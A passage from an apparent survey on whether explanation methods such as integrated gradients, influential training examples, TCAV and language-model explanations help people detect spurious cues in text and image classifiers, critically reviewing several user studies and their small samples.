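The cues predicted the label in training but not in the test reviews. Nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning each did three tasks, with a different method and a different kind of cue in each. In each task, they saw ten reviews that the classifier had misclassified and named the most probable artifacts.

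| What the students saw | Accuracy in identifying the cue | Queries to the classifier | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Words highlighted by integrated gradients | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted words (TFA) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Idahl and colleagues argue that a benchmark for debugging should cover both the efficiency and the effectiveness of explanations, and this study recorded both. Most students who saw whole training reviews without highlights gave up early.

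The low score for unhighlighted reviews is striking, but the difference between the other two methods is weak evidence that one is better. With nine people, one student's score can shift the average by up to about 11 points, so one or two students could account for the 15.4-point gap. The researchers don't report how much the students' scores varied. They also paired methods with cues at random, so one method may have had more of the easy cues.

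The students had a lot of help beyond the highlighting. The researchers had told them that artifacts were correlations between a review's sentiment and the presence or absence of specific words. The students could also type in their own text and see the prediction. With almost 29 queries, a student could test many suspected words, so some of the success may be due to testing rather than highlighting. A group with queries but no explanations would have separated the two effects, but the study did not include one.

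Even with this help, the students' average accuracy was below 50 percent with the best method. The researchers scored each token by averaging its slopes, which did badly in the tests with planted tokens, so better scores might have improved the results. But a developer who doesn't know that the fault is a word, or that there is a fault, has a harder task than these students did.

### Seeing a word without understanding it

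A reader may notice a highlighted word and still not know how to interpret it. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained simple classifiers to separate 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from 800 fake ones. "Chicago" was one of the words that most reliably predicted a fake review. They showed eight people eight reviews, each with a prediction and highlighted words. All eight participants were confused. Some ignored the highlights, while others made up explanations that had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

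In a second phase, a language model explained each highlighted word. For "Chicago", it said that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names. The participants then began to think about patterns of language instead of single words, and most accepted some explanations and rejected others. Qu and colleagues also cite their larger study of 220 people, in which those who had seen such explanations were better at spotting fake reviews on their own than those who had seen only the highlighted words.

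But these explanations could lead a developer to think an artifact is a good reason for a prediction and stop investigating it. Travelers wrote the genuine reviews and crowd workers wrote the fake ones, so "Chicago" may reflect how those workers approached a writing task rather than how people fake reviews in general. Qu and colleagues regard it as part of a real pattern, and found that city names also predicted fake reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. Crowd workers wrote those fakes too, so the new cities don't rule out an artifact, just as new genres didn't for MultiNLI.

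In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, participants rated explanations written by language models above highlighted words on all six measures, including satisfaction and understandability. They weren't looking for a fault in the classifier, so their ratings don't show which kind of explanation is better for debugging. Readers can also misjudge highlights. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that a word's length affected how influential people thought it was, even though the display showed its influence directly.

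Phrases in context may be easier to interpret than single words, but they don't always give enough information to explain an error. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five PhD students 30 minutes to explore a BERT news classifier. Their tool splits the classifier's internal activity into 6,144 features and can rank them by how often the classifier is wrong on texts that activate them. Some students found features with high error rates, but the short snippets didn't show whether the classifier or the label was wrong. The researchers planted no cue, so the study tested the tool's usability rather than whether people can find shortcuts with it.

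### Cues that nobody suspects

The main study of unsuspected cues used images. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on false cues and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

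| Explanation | Sound classifier, not told | Sound classifier, told | Faulty classifier, not told | Faulty classifier, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Among people who didn't know about false cues, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3. The highlights seem to have made them warier, but a median of 3 doesn't show that they rejected the classifier. Only people who were warned and used TCAV gave a median rating below the midpoint. The ratings also don't show whether anyone identified the cue.

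An earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photos in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing any explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

The conditions made this cue easier to find. The students saw ten predictions, including a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, both misclassified. The researchers also asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. All of them had taken a graduate course in machine learning, and nearly half suspected snow without any highlighting.

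Adebayo and colleagues also found a risk of false alarms. They added a tag to the images and measured how closely each method's highlights matched it, where 1 is a perfect match. For the plain gradient on dog photos, the score was 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A person who saw the tag highlighted could therefore have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on it.

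Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend to text. But in text too, attribution can't highlight a cue that is missing from the inputs a person looks at. A developer would have to read about 750 random SNLI pairs for a 95 percent chance of seeing "Nobody" at least once.

Text offers a way around this, because a word looks the same wherever it occurs and can be put in a list, unlike a blurred background in an image. A developer can read a list of words scored over a whole corpus without guessing which inputs to open. But she still has to recognize the fault, and "Chicago" would be as puzzling on a list as it was in a review.

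Abstract artifacts such as length and word overlap are more like the blur and won't appear on the list. A program can find some of them without a human search. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of UNMASK on data about which chatbot responses people prefer, it found patterns in length, list items and formatting. In one of the six parts of the dataset, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical filter. The researchers couldn't tell whether that part had no such cues or had cues that their short programs couldn't express.
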